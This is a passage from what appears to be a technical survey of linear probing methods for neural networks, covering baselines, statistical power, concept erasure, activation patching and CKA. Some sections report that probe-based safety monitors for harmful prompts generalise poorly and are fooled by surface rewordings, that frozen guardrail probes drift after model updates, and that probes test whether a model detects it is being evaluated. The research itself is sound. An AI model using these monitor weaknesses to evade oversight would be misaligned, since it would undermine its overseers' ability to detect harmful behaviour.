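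where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* is the distance between the classes along the best direction, in units of their spread (psychologists call this distance d′, or sensitivity). At *s* = 4 the AUC is already 0.998. For sentences that differ only in a demographic word, such as "man" and "woman", Hai and Li measured values of *s* from about 8 to 40. All of these give an AUC of 1.000, although the separation differs by a factor of five.

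The obvious remedy is to measure something continuous, such as the margin, which is how far the examples lie from the probe's boundary. The margin of Wilam's probes rose from 13.8 at the first checkpoint to 16.5 at 84 billion tokens, then fell to 14.8 at the end. The margin also depends on how strongly the fitting procedure penalises large weights, so that procedure has to be identical at every checkpoint.

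### A classifier that sees only the text

If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has made the labels easier to read. The probe may still be reading something other than the intended concept, because training also makes many other properties easier to read, including some that merely correlate with the labels. A classifier that doesn't use the network can reveal this.

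*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for malicious requests with naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. The probes separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with more than 98% accuracy in several families of language models. Naive Bayes did nearly as well, with more than 95% accuracy on most pairs of datasets. The probes failed badly on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 99.4% accuracy on held-out prompts from the datasets it was fitted on, but it recognised 0.5% or less of the harmful prompts in two others.

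Wang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these as malicious. When the researchers had the harmless prompts paraphrased, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

That result is strong evidence about what these probes learned but much weaker evidence about what the models represent. In the training data, harm and a certain style of request occur together, so a probe can get the labels right by reading either one, and fitting does not favour harm over style. The result could be different on data where the two occur separately. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes on prompts whose safe and unsafe versions share the same alarming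 words. These probes beat text-only classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on unseen types of prompt, but by as little as 0.03 on an independent set.

The text-only classifier also has to be simple for the comparison to be informative. Activations contain no information that isn't already in the text, so a powerful enough text classifier would match any probe. Word counts are a sensible choice because nobody would say that a classifier using only word counts had learned the concept of harm.

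### Why subtracting a baseline can mislead

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can understate the network's contribution. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech for 90% of words in a text, and an activation encodes the part of speech only for the other 10%, such as "book" used as a verb. A probe on the activations does much worse than a probe on the words, so the difference is negative, even though the activations contain exactly the information the words lack.

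Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. Let *B* be the baseline, for instance the word's fixed vector before any context has come in. One probe gets *B* joined to the activation *h*, and the other gets *B* joined to a string of zeros:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

In the example this is about +10 points. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates a conditional version of usable information, the number of bits that *h* adds for a reader who already has *B*:

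$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B, h).$$

With plain subtraction, ELMo's first layer scores 0.20 bits on fine-grained English tags and its second scores 0.16. With conditioning, the scores are 0.21 and 0.20, so most of the first layer's advantage was information about the word itself. The first layer is still slightly ahead, whereas selectivity favoured the second, so the two corrections can rank the layers differently. In RoBERTa, with plain subtraction, information about parts of speech seems to decay in the later layers. Conditioning shows that only the part already in the word vectors decays, while the part that comes from context lasts much deeper into the network. For sentiment and for names of people and places, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

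*B* does not have to be a word vector. If *B* were the activations from an older checkpoint, the same formula would measure what a probe can read from a newer checkpoint but not from the older one.

Subtraction has another weakness, which comes from fitting classifiers on limited data. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training by fitting a probe to separate those questions from comparable ones the model could not have seen. Such a probe will use any difference between the two sets, so Braun compared it with a broad collection of text-only features: averaged token vectors, counts of character sequences, surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

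In simulations where there was nothing to find, Braun then varied the number of text-only features. A test on the probe's advantage over the baseline gave false alarms 3% of the time with 96 features, within the intended 5%, but 99% of the time with 1,200, so adding controls made the test less strict. A classifier with more features needs more data to find the direction that separates the classes. The larger baseline therefore did worse on the same number of questions (57% accuracy against 65%), which made the probe look better by comparison. Conditional probing should tend to err the other way, because the probe with access to the activations has more coordinates to fit.

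Braun's solution was to test how accuracy varies across layers instead of how high it is. If the weights *w*_ℓ on the layers add up to zero, the baseline drops out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\text{Acc}_\ell - \text{Acc}_{\text{text}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{Acc}_\ell.$$

This also needed corrections, because accuracy varies across layers even between two sets of unseen questions. Braun estimated that variation from splits of the reference questions, but on real models the estimate was noisier than the chance variation in the test. When Braun accounted for the estimate's uncertainty, the *p*-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the procedure was inconclusive. It remains unknown whether language models have a direction for "seen before".

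Braun also requires checks that apply to probing more generally. One check runs the entire procedure on two random halves of the reference set, where it should find nothing. Others use random labels, random directions in place of the real activations, and sets matched for length. To judge significance, Braun shuffles the labels and refits the probe each time. Resampling the test items with a fixed probe ignores chance variation in the fit. In the simulations, this gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with about 2% for refitting.

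### New words and new templates

Test items can closely resemble training items even when none are exact copies. If a dataset consists of five sentence patterns filled with different nouns, a random split puts every pattern and most nouns in both the training and test sets. Researchers usually guard against this by holding out whole groups of similar items. For example, Wilam tested probes on code whose structural pattern was absent from the training set, and Hai and Li kept sentences about the same profession in the same frame on the same side of the split.

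A study of word learning shows how much depends on the choice of groups. Children learn not only that balls are round but also that names for objects tend to go with shapes, and they apply this to new names. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small transformers on sentences in an invented vocabulary, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each noun always came with the same shape word ("mundi" for "blicket"), while the words for colour and texture varied. A linear probe then identified the noun's shape from the activations, out of ten possible shapes, with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% when the labels were shuffled.

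Given a noun that had not occurred in training, the models chose the right one of two shape words 50% to 52% of the time. This result by itself doesn't show that they failed to learn that names go with shapes. Nothing in training or in the prompt connected the new noun with any shape, so even a learner that understood this would have had to guess. In a follow-up experiment, Cacioli put one example sentence with a new noun before the question. The shape word from the example became more likely, but by about as much when the question was about a different new noun. This shows that the models had picked up a recently used word without attaching it to the noun.

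So the probe's 99.2% reflects a set of stored pairs, and the general rule that would extend them to new names was absent, or at least had no effect on the answers. Testing a probe only on familiar nouns cannot distinguish stored pairs from a general rule. Cacioli also traced part of the failure to the input. The vectors for new nouns had never been trained, and the activations they produced were almost identical (an average cosine similarity of 0.999, against 0.728 for familiar nouns). When Cacioli swapped in the vectors of familiar nouns, the difference disappeared. Anyone who tests a probe or a model on invented words should first check that the network can distinguish the words.

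### The wording of the prompt

Holding out items does not help if every item is presented with the same instructions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies a method for detecting whether a language model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers separately average the activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then take the difference between the averages as a direction. They score the model by how well that direction separates other test prompts from ordinary ones.

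Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same tasks into all 36 combinations. Two directions computed from different tasks in the same wording were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37. The wording also determined whether scores rose or fell with model size. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, they rose for 21 of the combinations and fell for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether scores rise or fall, and both of their results lie within Noël's range.

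The models themselves accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A standard formula from psychological testing shows what would help. With *k* wordings and *n* samples of tasks, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$R = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{W}{k} + \dfrac{T}{n} + \dfrac{E}{kn}}.$$

Here *M* is the variance between models, *W* measures how much the models' ranking changes with the wording, *T* measures how much it changes with the task, and *E* is the remaining variance. With one wording and one sample of tasks, reliability was 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Adding tasks shrinks only the *T* and *E* terms and could never raise reliability above 0.021. Adding wordings could raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would give a reliability of 0.8, on the generous assumption that models really differ as much as their published scores do. These numbers are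 rough because they come from only four models. In two other families, the models again accounted for a small share of the variance, but the sizes of the components differed considerably.

Word counts were a problem here too, since they separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with no relevant content by randomly flipping the sign of each example's contribution, and these reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. These results don't settle whether language models represent being tested, but they are a reason to compare checkpoints on identical prompts and to repeat the comparison in several wordings.

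### When a failed probe is evidence of absence

A probe that scores near chance raises the opposite problem. The concept may be missing, or the experiment may be too small to find it. Hai and Li treat this as a question of statistical power. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the AUC on *n*₊ positive and *n*₋ negative test examples averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}.$$

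With 50 examples of each class, the standard deviation of the AUC at chance is 0.058. A one-sided test at the 5% level then requires an AUC of about 0.595, and a probe needs a true AUC of about 0.64 to pass it four times out of five. An experiment of this size will usually miss a true AUC of 0.55. With 500 examples of each class, a true AUC of 0.545 is enough to pass four times out of five. These figures assume a separate test set. When Hai and Li used cross-validation, in which every example takes a turn in the test set, the standard deviation was up to 1.3 times larger, and they recommend multiplying the calculated value by 1.4 to be safe.

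The concept may also be absent from most of the inputs, however well the model represents it. Let α be the share of texts that contain any evidence of, say, a person's gender. An AUC compares random pairs, so the best possible value averages over pairs in which both texts, one text or neither contains such evidence:

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

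If α is 0.3, this AUC cannot exceed 0.755, however large *s* is. The same model can therefore produce an AUC of 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" and a mediocre one on ordinary text.

Hai and Li turn this into a threshold, the smallest α that a probe can detect with *n* test examples:

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}},$$

where δ is the accepted rate of false alarms, γ the accepted rate of misses, and the *z* values are the matching points of the normal distribution. Below the threshold, they argue, the honest report is "underpowered" and not "unbiased". The approximation holds only when *s* is small, though, and their own measurements on language models start at about 8. For *s* = 8, a thousand test examples and the same error rates as before, it gives 2.0%. Solving the full equation gives 4.7%, which in terms of sample size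 is a difference of roughly a factor of five. It is safer to use the full equation.

Even with enough data, a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent. An equivalence test can address this by fixing in advance the smallest effect that would matter and checking whether the data exclude it. Cacioli ran one on the models' answers about new nouns. The data excluded a departure from chance of 10 points or more, but for the largest models they did not exclude one of 5 points. One can run the same test on a failed probe. If the data exclude an effect large enough to matter, the conclusion applies only to that kind of probe at that layer and position. A nonlinear probe, or a probe at a later layer, might still find the concept.

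## Does the network use what the probe reads?

Even a probe with high selectivity shows only that a property is readable from the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained LSTMs only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. On new sentences, a probe distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy for the networks trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% for the others.

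Much of the probes' accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the vectors started out random, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still nearly equal and above the 50% expected from guessing. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task in which the networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and probes identified those strings with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

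A model can also fail at a task even when a probe can read the property it needs. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, made pairs of street scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. In some cases a linear probe could read the difference, but the model answered the question about it incorrectly.

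To find out whether a network uses a property, we have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. In the version of the Paris example where training changed only the readout, a probe on the first coordinate does equally well before and after training. But setting that coordinate to zero has no effect on the answers before training, while after training it gives all four statements a sum of zero, so the network can't tell them apart.

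Removing a property tests whether it is necessary for the task, and inserting a different value tests whether this is enough to change the answer. Neither is quite the same as testing whether the network uses the property. Suppose a network holds two copies of a truth value and answers "true" if either copy is 1. It uses both copies, but deleting either one leaves every answer unchanged.

### Removing one direction

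The simplest removal takes the probe's weight vector, scales it to length 1 and subtracts from each activation whatever lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

After researchers try to remove a property from a network's representation, the old probe gives every input the same score. They often take a large fall in the network's accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (*Refit the Probe*, 2026) points out that both inferences assume the property is gone.

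Jiang's example is a network that writes a binary property *y* twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*). Let the probe use the first coordinate, *w* = (1, 0). Then *h* · *w* = *y*, and

$$h' = (y, y) - y\,(1, 0) = (0, y).$$

The old probe always gets 0, but a refitted probe reads *y* perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's answers collapse if the readout uses the first coordinate and stay the same if it uses the second. The property is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network could do without it.

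The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang trained 60 small networks, including transformers, LSTMs and Mambas (a newer recurrent design), to track one of three things: whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), how deeply brackets are nested, or the running product of a series of permutations. In 58 of the 60, a probe refitted after the removal scored within 0.02 of the original probe. For bracket depth in a transformer's first layer, both probes scored 1.000. For parity in Mamba's last layer, the original probe scored 0.987 and the refitted one scored 0.988.

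Removing the probe's direction still reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task. The losses on the other two tasks were between 0 and 4.9%, although an appendix lists larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Whichever figures are right, they measure how badly the networks performed after losing one of several usable directions. Fitting a new probe to the altered activations takes very little work and should come before any interpretation of a loss.

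Jiang found three more ways for such an experiment to go wrong:

- Researchers often rescale all coordinates to equal variance before fitting a probe. Converting the weights back magnifies coordinates that barely vary, and the resulting direction may hardly matter to the activations at all. In a pretrained Mamba, the parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% loss from removing it was uninformative.
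- When several layers tie for the best probe score, the choice between them is arbitrary. Removing the bracket-depth direction from a small Mamba cost 12% to 14% at one such layer and nothing at the next.
- The probe and the removal may act on different numbers. Some software, for example, returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step, whereas the intervention changes them before it.

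### Removing every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection repeats the removal. It fits a linear probe, projects out the probe's directions, and fits another probe to what is left, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. It also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, because removing many directions does damage regardless of what they contain. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% because its input included the words it was predicting.

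| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy when no words were hidden. When BERT had to guess hidden words, as it does in training, the removal lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property lowered BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

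The pattern of errors is evidence that the method removed part-of-speech information. With coarse parts of speech removed, accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. This difference makes sense because grammar nearly determines a conjunction, while a noun depends much more on the topic. Elazar and colleagues also supplied the correct part of speech alongside the damaged activations and retrained the output layer, which brought accuracy on visible words back to 97%. The method worked poorly for grammatical relations between words. It removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, after which accuracy was 7.1%, compared with 12.3% after random removal.

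Jiang applied the same procedure to the small networks and measured each loss as a fraction of the network's accuracy above chance. On parity and permutations, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random removal caused a loss of at most 0.039. Removing single directions had made these representations look unimportant.

Two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity also lost most of their accuracy after erasure. Accuracy fell by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random subspaces of the same size were removed. But the erasure was incomplete, since even after up to 256 of the 768 directions were removed, newly trained probes scored 0.54 on Pythia and 0.64 on Mamba, where guessing gives 0.5. The contrast was much weaker on bracket depth, because removing random directions alone lowered Pythia's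 accuracy by 0.42. Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure, which is right only if the removal damaged nothing except the target. The random control does not establish this, because random directions, though equal in number, are less likely than the erased ones to contain anything else the network needs.

### Removing as little as possible

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) made this objection to probe-based removal in general in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They found that even in a setting designed to favour the probe, it gave some weight to features other than the concept. Deleting the probe's directions can therefore damage those features. It can also leave the concept in place, as Jiang found by refitting probes.

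*LEACE* (2023) offers a partial remedy, a formula that erases a concept in one step. It rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The theorem covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy. For such a loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If all the averages coincide, the predictor might as well ignore the input. Among all linear maps (with a shift) that make the averages equal, the one that changes the activations least is

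$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]).$$

*W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the directions that covary with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

In Jiang's example the class averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the property lies along the diagonal. The formula sends both inputs to (½, ½), which erases *y*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that removing a concept with two values never requires deleting more than one direction (after the rescaling). So Jiang's result counts only against deleting the probe's direction, not against deleting a single direction in general. A probe gives less weight to noisy coordinates, so its direction usually differs from the line that joins the class averages.

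The choice of method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, removing 17 dimensions from one layer at a time. Iterative projection had removed 360 and still left the property partly readable. Iterative projection did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE's more careful erasure had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B with the same method raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no effect. An older method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than guessing words by their frequency (2.90). Parts of speech clearly matter to the model's predictions, but the older method would have overstated the damage by a factor of about two and a half.

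This does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues. Equalising the class averages also removes some of the information about anything else that correlates with the labels. If most of the true statements in a dataset are affirmative, erasing truth will also erase some of the information about wording. Data in which truth and wording vary independently would avoid this.

Linear erasure also says nothing about nonlinear encodings. Take the activation (*a*, *b*) and the XOR of the two bits. The average activation is (½, ½) whether the XOR is 0 or 1, so the formula changes nothing, and a nonlinear readout can still compute the XOR. (The theorem covers only convex losses. Accuracy is not one, which is why a linear rule can still get three of the four cases right, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUC.)

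In trained networks, a property sometimes seems to survive erasure. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, so the later layers must have rebuilt the property from what was left. In one of Jiang's small Mambas, erasing 23 directions from the last layer reduced a newly trained parity probe to chance accuracy, yet the network still solved the task. The parity was presumably still in those activations in a form that linear probes miss. Removing nonlinear encodings in general may be infeasible. Jiang cites a 2022 study in which erasure that protected against one kind of nonlinear classifier did not protect against another.

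If the network's accuracy doesn't fall after all linear information about a property is erased from a layer, the network can do without the linear form of that property at that layer. If accuracy falls, the network needed something that the erasure removed, but further controls are needed to show that this was the property itself.

### Steering and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, to test whether the answer changes as expected if the property had changed. It mainly tests sufficiency. But steering can also be used to delete a concept, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of the LEACE formula when activations have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation in all directions.

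Belinkov describes an early experiment of this kind, by Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018. They adjusted a language model's activations to improve a probe's predictions of whether the subject was singular or plural. The model then got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, and its predictions on ordinary text changed little. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Belinkov contrasts this with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probes do not always do so. The results for phrase boundaries and parts of speech in BERT suggest that both conclusions can be true.

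Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a real input. For example, one can save an activation while a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substitute it for the corresponding activation while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", replacing that activation was sufficient to change the answer. One can also patch between two checkpoints instead of two inputs. Jiang patched the fine-tuned Mamba-130M one block before its end, at the position of the answer. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the model's score for the right answer on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. A patch this late and this large is bound to work fairly well, since it copies everything in the activation, not just the property being studied. The result shows that the activation almost entirely determines the answer, but not which property in it does so.

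To be more specific, one can patch a single direction *v* of length 1, giving input B the value that input A has along it:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing an activation within a chosen subspace can produce the expected output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output, with hidden activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and readout 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Only the third coordinate carries *x* to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0.

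Now patch from *x* = 3 into *x* = 1 along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that does not involve the third coordinate. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and the formula adds (1, 1, 0) to the latter:

$$h_B' = (2, 1, 1), \qquad 2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3.$$

The output is 3, the same as if we had patched the third coordinate. The difference between the inputs along the first coordinate has pushed the second to a value it never takes in normal operation.

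Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had traced how it does this and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that cut the model's preference for the right name by 47% when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. Patching the whole MLP did not reduce the preference at all, which makes the larger effect of patching only part of it suspicious.

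The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything downstream. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, its effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, between the components that write and read the names' positions, kept most of its effect in the equivalent test, falling from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% means that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name.

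Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network does illustrate a difficulty with the definition, because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, one can rotate its hidden coordinates so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that transmits the number, without changing the network's outputs. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. In either case, a successful patch shows that a change along the direction can alter the answer, but showing that the network normally relies on that direction takes other evidence.

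### Removing what feeds the probe

Researchers can also intervene earlier in the network, on the parts that produce the probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) approximated the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they traced which features raised a probe's score for a concept and which raised the probability of the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. When they instead removed the features that contributed only to the next token, the most likely token changed every time and the toxicity score fell by 0.7.

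This result is partly expected, because Palit and colleagues selected each set of features for its effect on one target and excluded the features that influenced both. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the next token in 38% of cases. The next token of an ordinary text also need not depend on whether the text is toxic, so the result does not show how the model would answer a question about toxicity. The separation was weaker for truth. Removing the features that affected only the truth score lowered it from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

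## How can one tell whether a representation has changed between two versions of a model?

To compare two checkpoints of a model, researchers run the same labelled inputs through both and record the activations at the same layer and position. A refitted probe tests whether the concept is still linearly decodable in the new checkpoint, and a frozen probe from the old one tests whether it is still in the same place. One can also measure how far the concept's direction has turned. The direction *v* is usually the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones, and the angle θ between the two checkpoints' directions follows from

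$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_{\text{old}} \cdot v_{\text{new}}}{\|v_{\text{old}}\|\,\|v_{\text{new}}\|}.$$

The remaining common measurement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. It does not measure any particular concept.

The four can disagree, as small changes to the Paris example show. In the original activations, the first coordinate represents truth and the second represents wording, and each is either 1 or −1. The frozen probe outputs "true" when the first coordinate is positive.

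| Change to the activations | Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Frozen probe's AUC | Angle | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 90° | 1.00 |
| Add 2 to the truth coordinate | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| Triple the wording coordinate | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 0° | 0.78 |
| After tripling, set truth to 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | undefined | 0.99 |

Only the change in the last row, which starts from the tripled version, destroys the concept. CKA barely changes there because truth accounted for only a tenth of the variance. But CKA falls to 0.78 when wording is stretched, which leaves the representation of truth intact.

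Adding 2 to the truth coordinate makes every score positive, so the frozen probe classifies all four statements as true. Its AUC stays perfect because the true statements still score above the false ones. This also happens with real probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found no AUC change above 0.0058 across 18 comparisons of public model updates, but one probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% at a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

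A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy is ambiguous until someone refits the probe to the new model. If the refitted probe does well, the concept has moved or shifted. If it also fails, the concept is no longer linearly decodable at that layer, or the experiment was too small. A frozen probe can also keep working even if the representation has changed, because its score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weights.

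### A common scale and identical prompts

The angle between two concept directions is easy to misjudge because a few coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than the rest. Suppose the class averages differ by (50, 1, 0) in the old checkpoint and by (50, 0, 1) in the new one. The cosine is 0.9996, so the directions look identical. But suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 500 and the other two have a standard deviation of 1. The difference of 50 is then a tenth of a standard deviation and could easily be chance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.01.

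Tsatsos measured how much this matters on a 7-billion-parameter model and a distilled version of it. Without scaling, the cosine between their directions for unsafe prompts ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which subset of the prompts went into the calculation. With scaling, it averaged 0.82 and was stable. Both checkpoints should be divided by the same numbers, normally the old checkpoint's standard deviations, because otherwise the two directions are in slightly different units. (In practice this made little difference: scaling each model by its own standard deviations changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers Tsatsos used.)

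If the researcher standardised the activations before fitting the probe, the old means and standard deviations are part of the frozen probe and have to stay fixed too. Recomputing them on the new checkpoint would undo shifts like the one in the table.

The prompts have to be identical because a change of wording can turn a direction further than training does. The directions Noël computed from different wordings of the same contrast were about 68° apart. A researcher who gives a base model plain text and its successor the same text in a chat format could therefore mistake the effect of the format for an effect of training. Giving both models plain text avoids this, but it means running the chat model outside its usual format.

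Two probes fitted on identical prompts can differ even when the underlying directions agree, because fitting chooses somewhat arbitrarily among directions that work about equally well. The angle between the probes is therefore not a measurement of rotation. In Tsatsos's four distilled models, the cosines between the weights of the old and new probes were 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the differences between class averages. Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes for the same model differ, and so treats the probe cosines only as lower bounds on agreement.

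### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. Put the activations for *n* inputs in the rows of a matrix *X* for the old checkpoint and *Y* for the new one, and subtract from each column its average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

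where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator has a second form that is easier to interpret:

$$\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)(y_i \cdot y_j).$$

Here *x*_i and *y*_i are the centred activations for input *i*. CKA takes the dot product of every pair of activations within each checkpoint and measures how well the two sets of dot products agree. Rotating the activations changes none of the dot products. Uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, which the denominator cancels. Stretching a single coordinate changes them unevenly, which is why tripling the wording coordinate lowered CKA.

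A measure that also ignores stretching has some appeal, since a later layer could undo the stretching, but it can fail when there are few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs, a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map is useless because it gives the same score for all representations, provided the activations are not degenerate. A language model typically has thousands of coordinates, and many probing datasets have only hundreds of prompts.

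With so few inputs, CKA is also biased upwards. For unrelated random activations with *P* coordinates each, an approximation in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reduces to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + n + 1}.$$

With 450 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated representations would score about 0.90. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so the inflation should usually be smaller, but it does not disappear. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity, shuffling which response belonged to which image barely lowered the score.

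The bias comes from the terms with *i* = *j*. Each input's dot product with itself is large in both checkpoints, however unrelated they are, and with few inputs these terms make up much of the sum. A debiased version of CKA leaves them out and adjusts the rest, and on unrelated data it stays near zero. It is still not exactly unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend a related distance when data are scarce. If *S*(*X*, *Y*) is the average product of dot products in the numerator, taken over the whole population of inputs, the distance is

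$$\text{CKD}^2 = S(X,X) + S(Y,Y) - 2\,S(X,Y).$$

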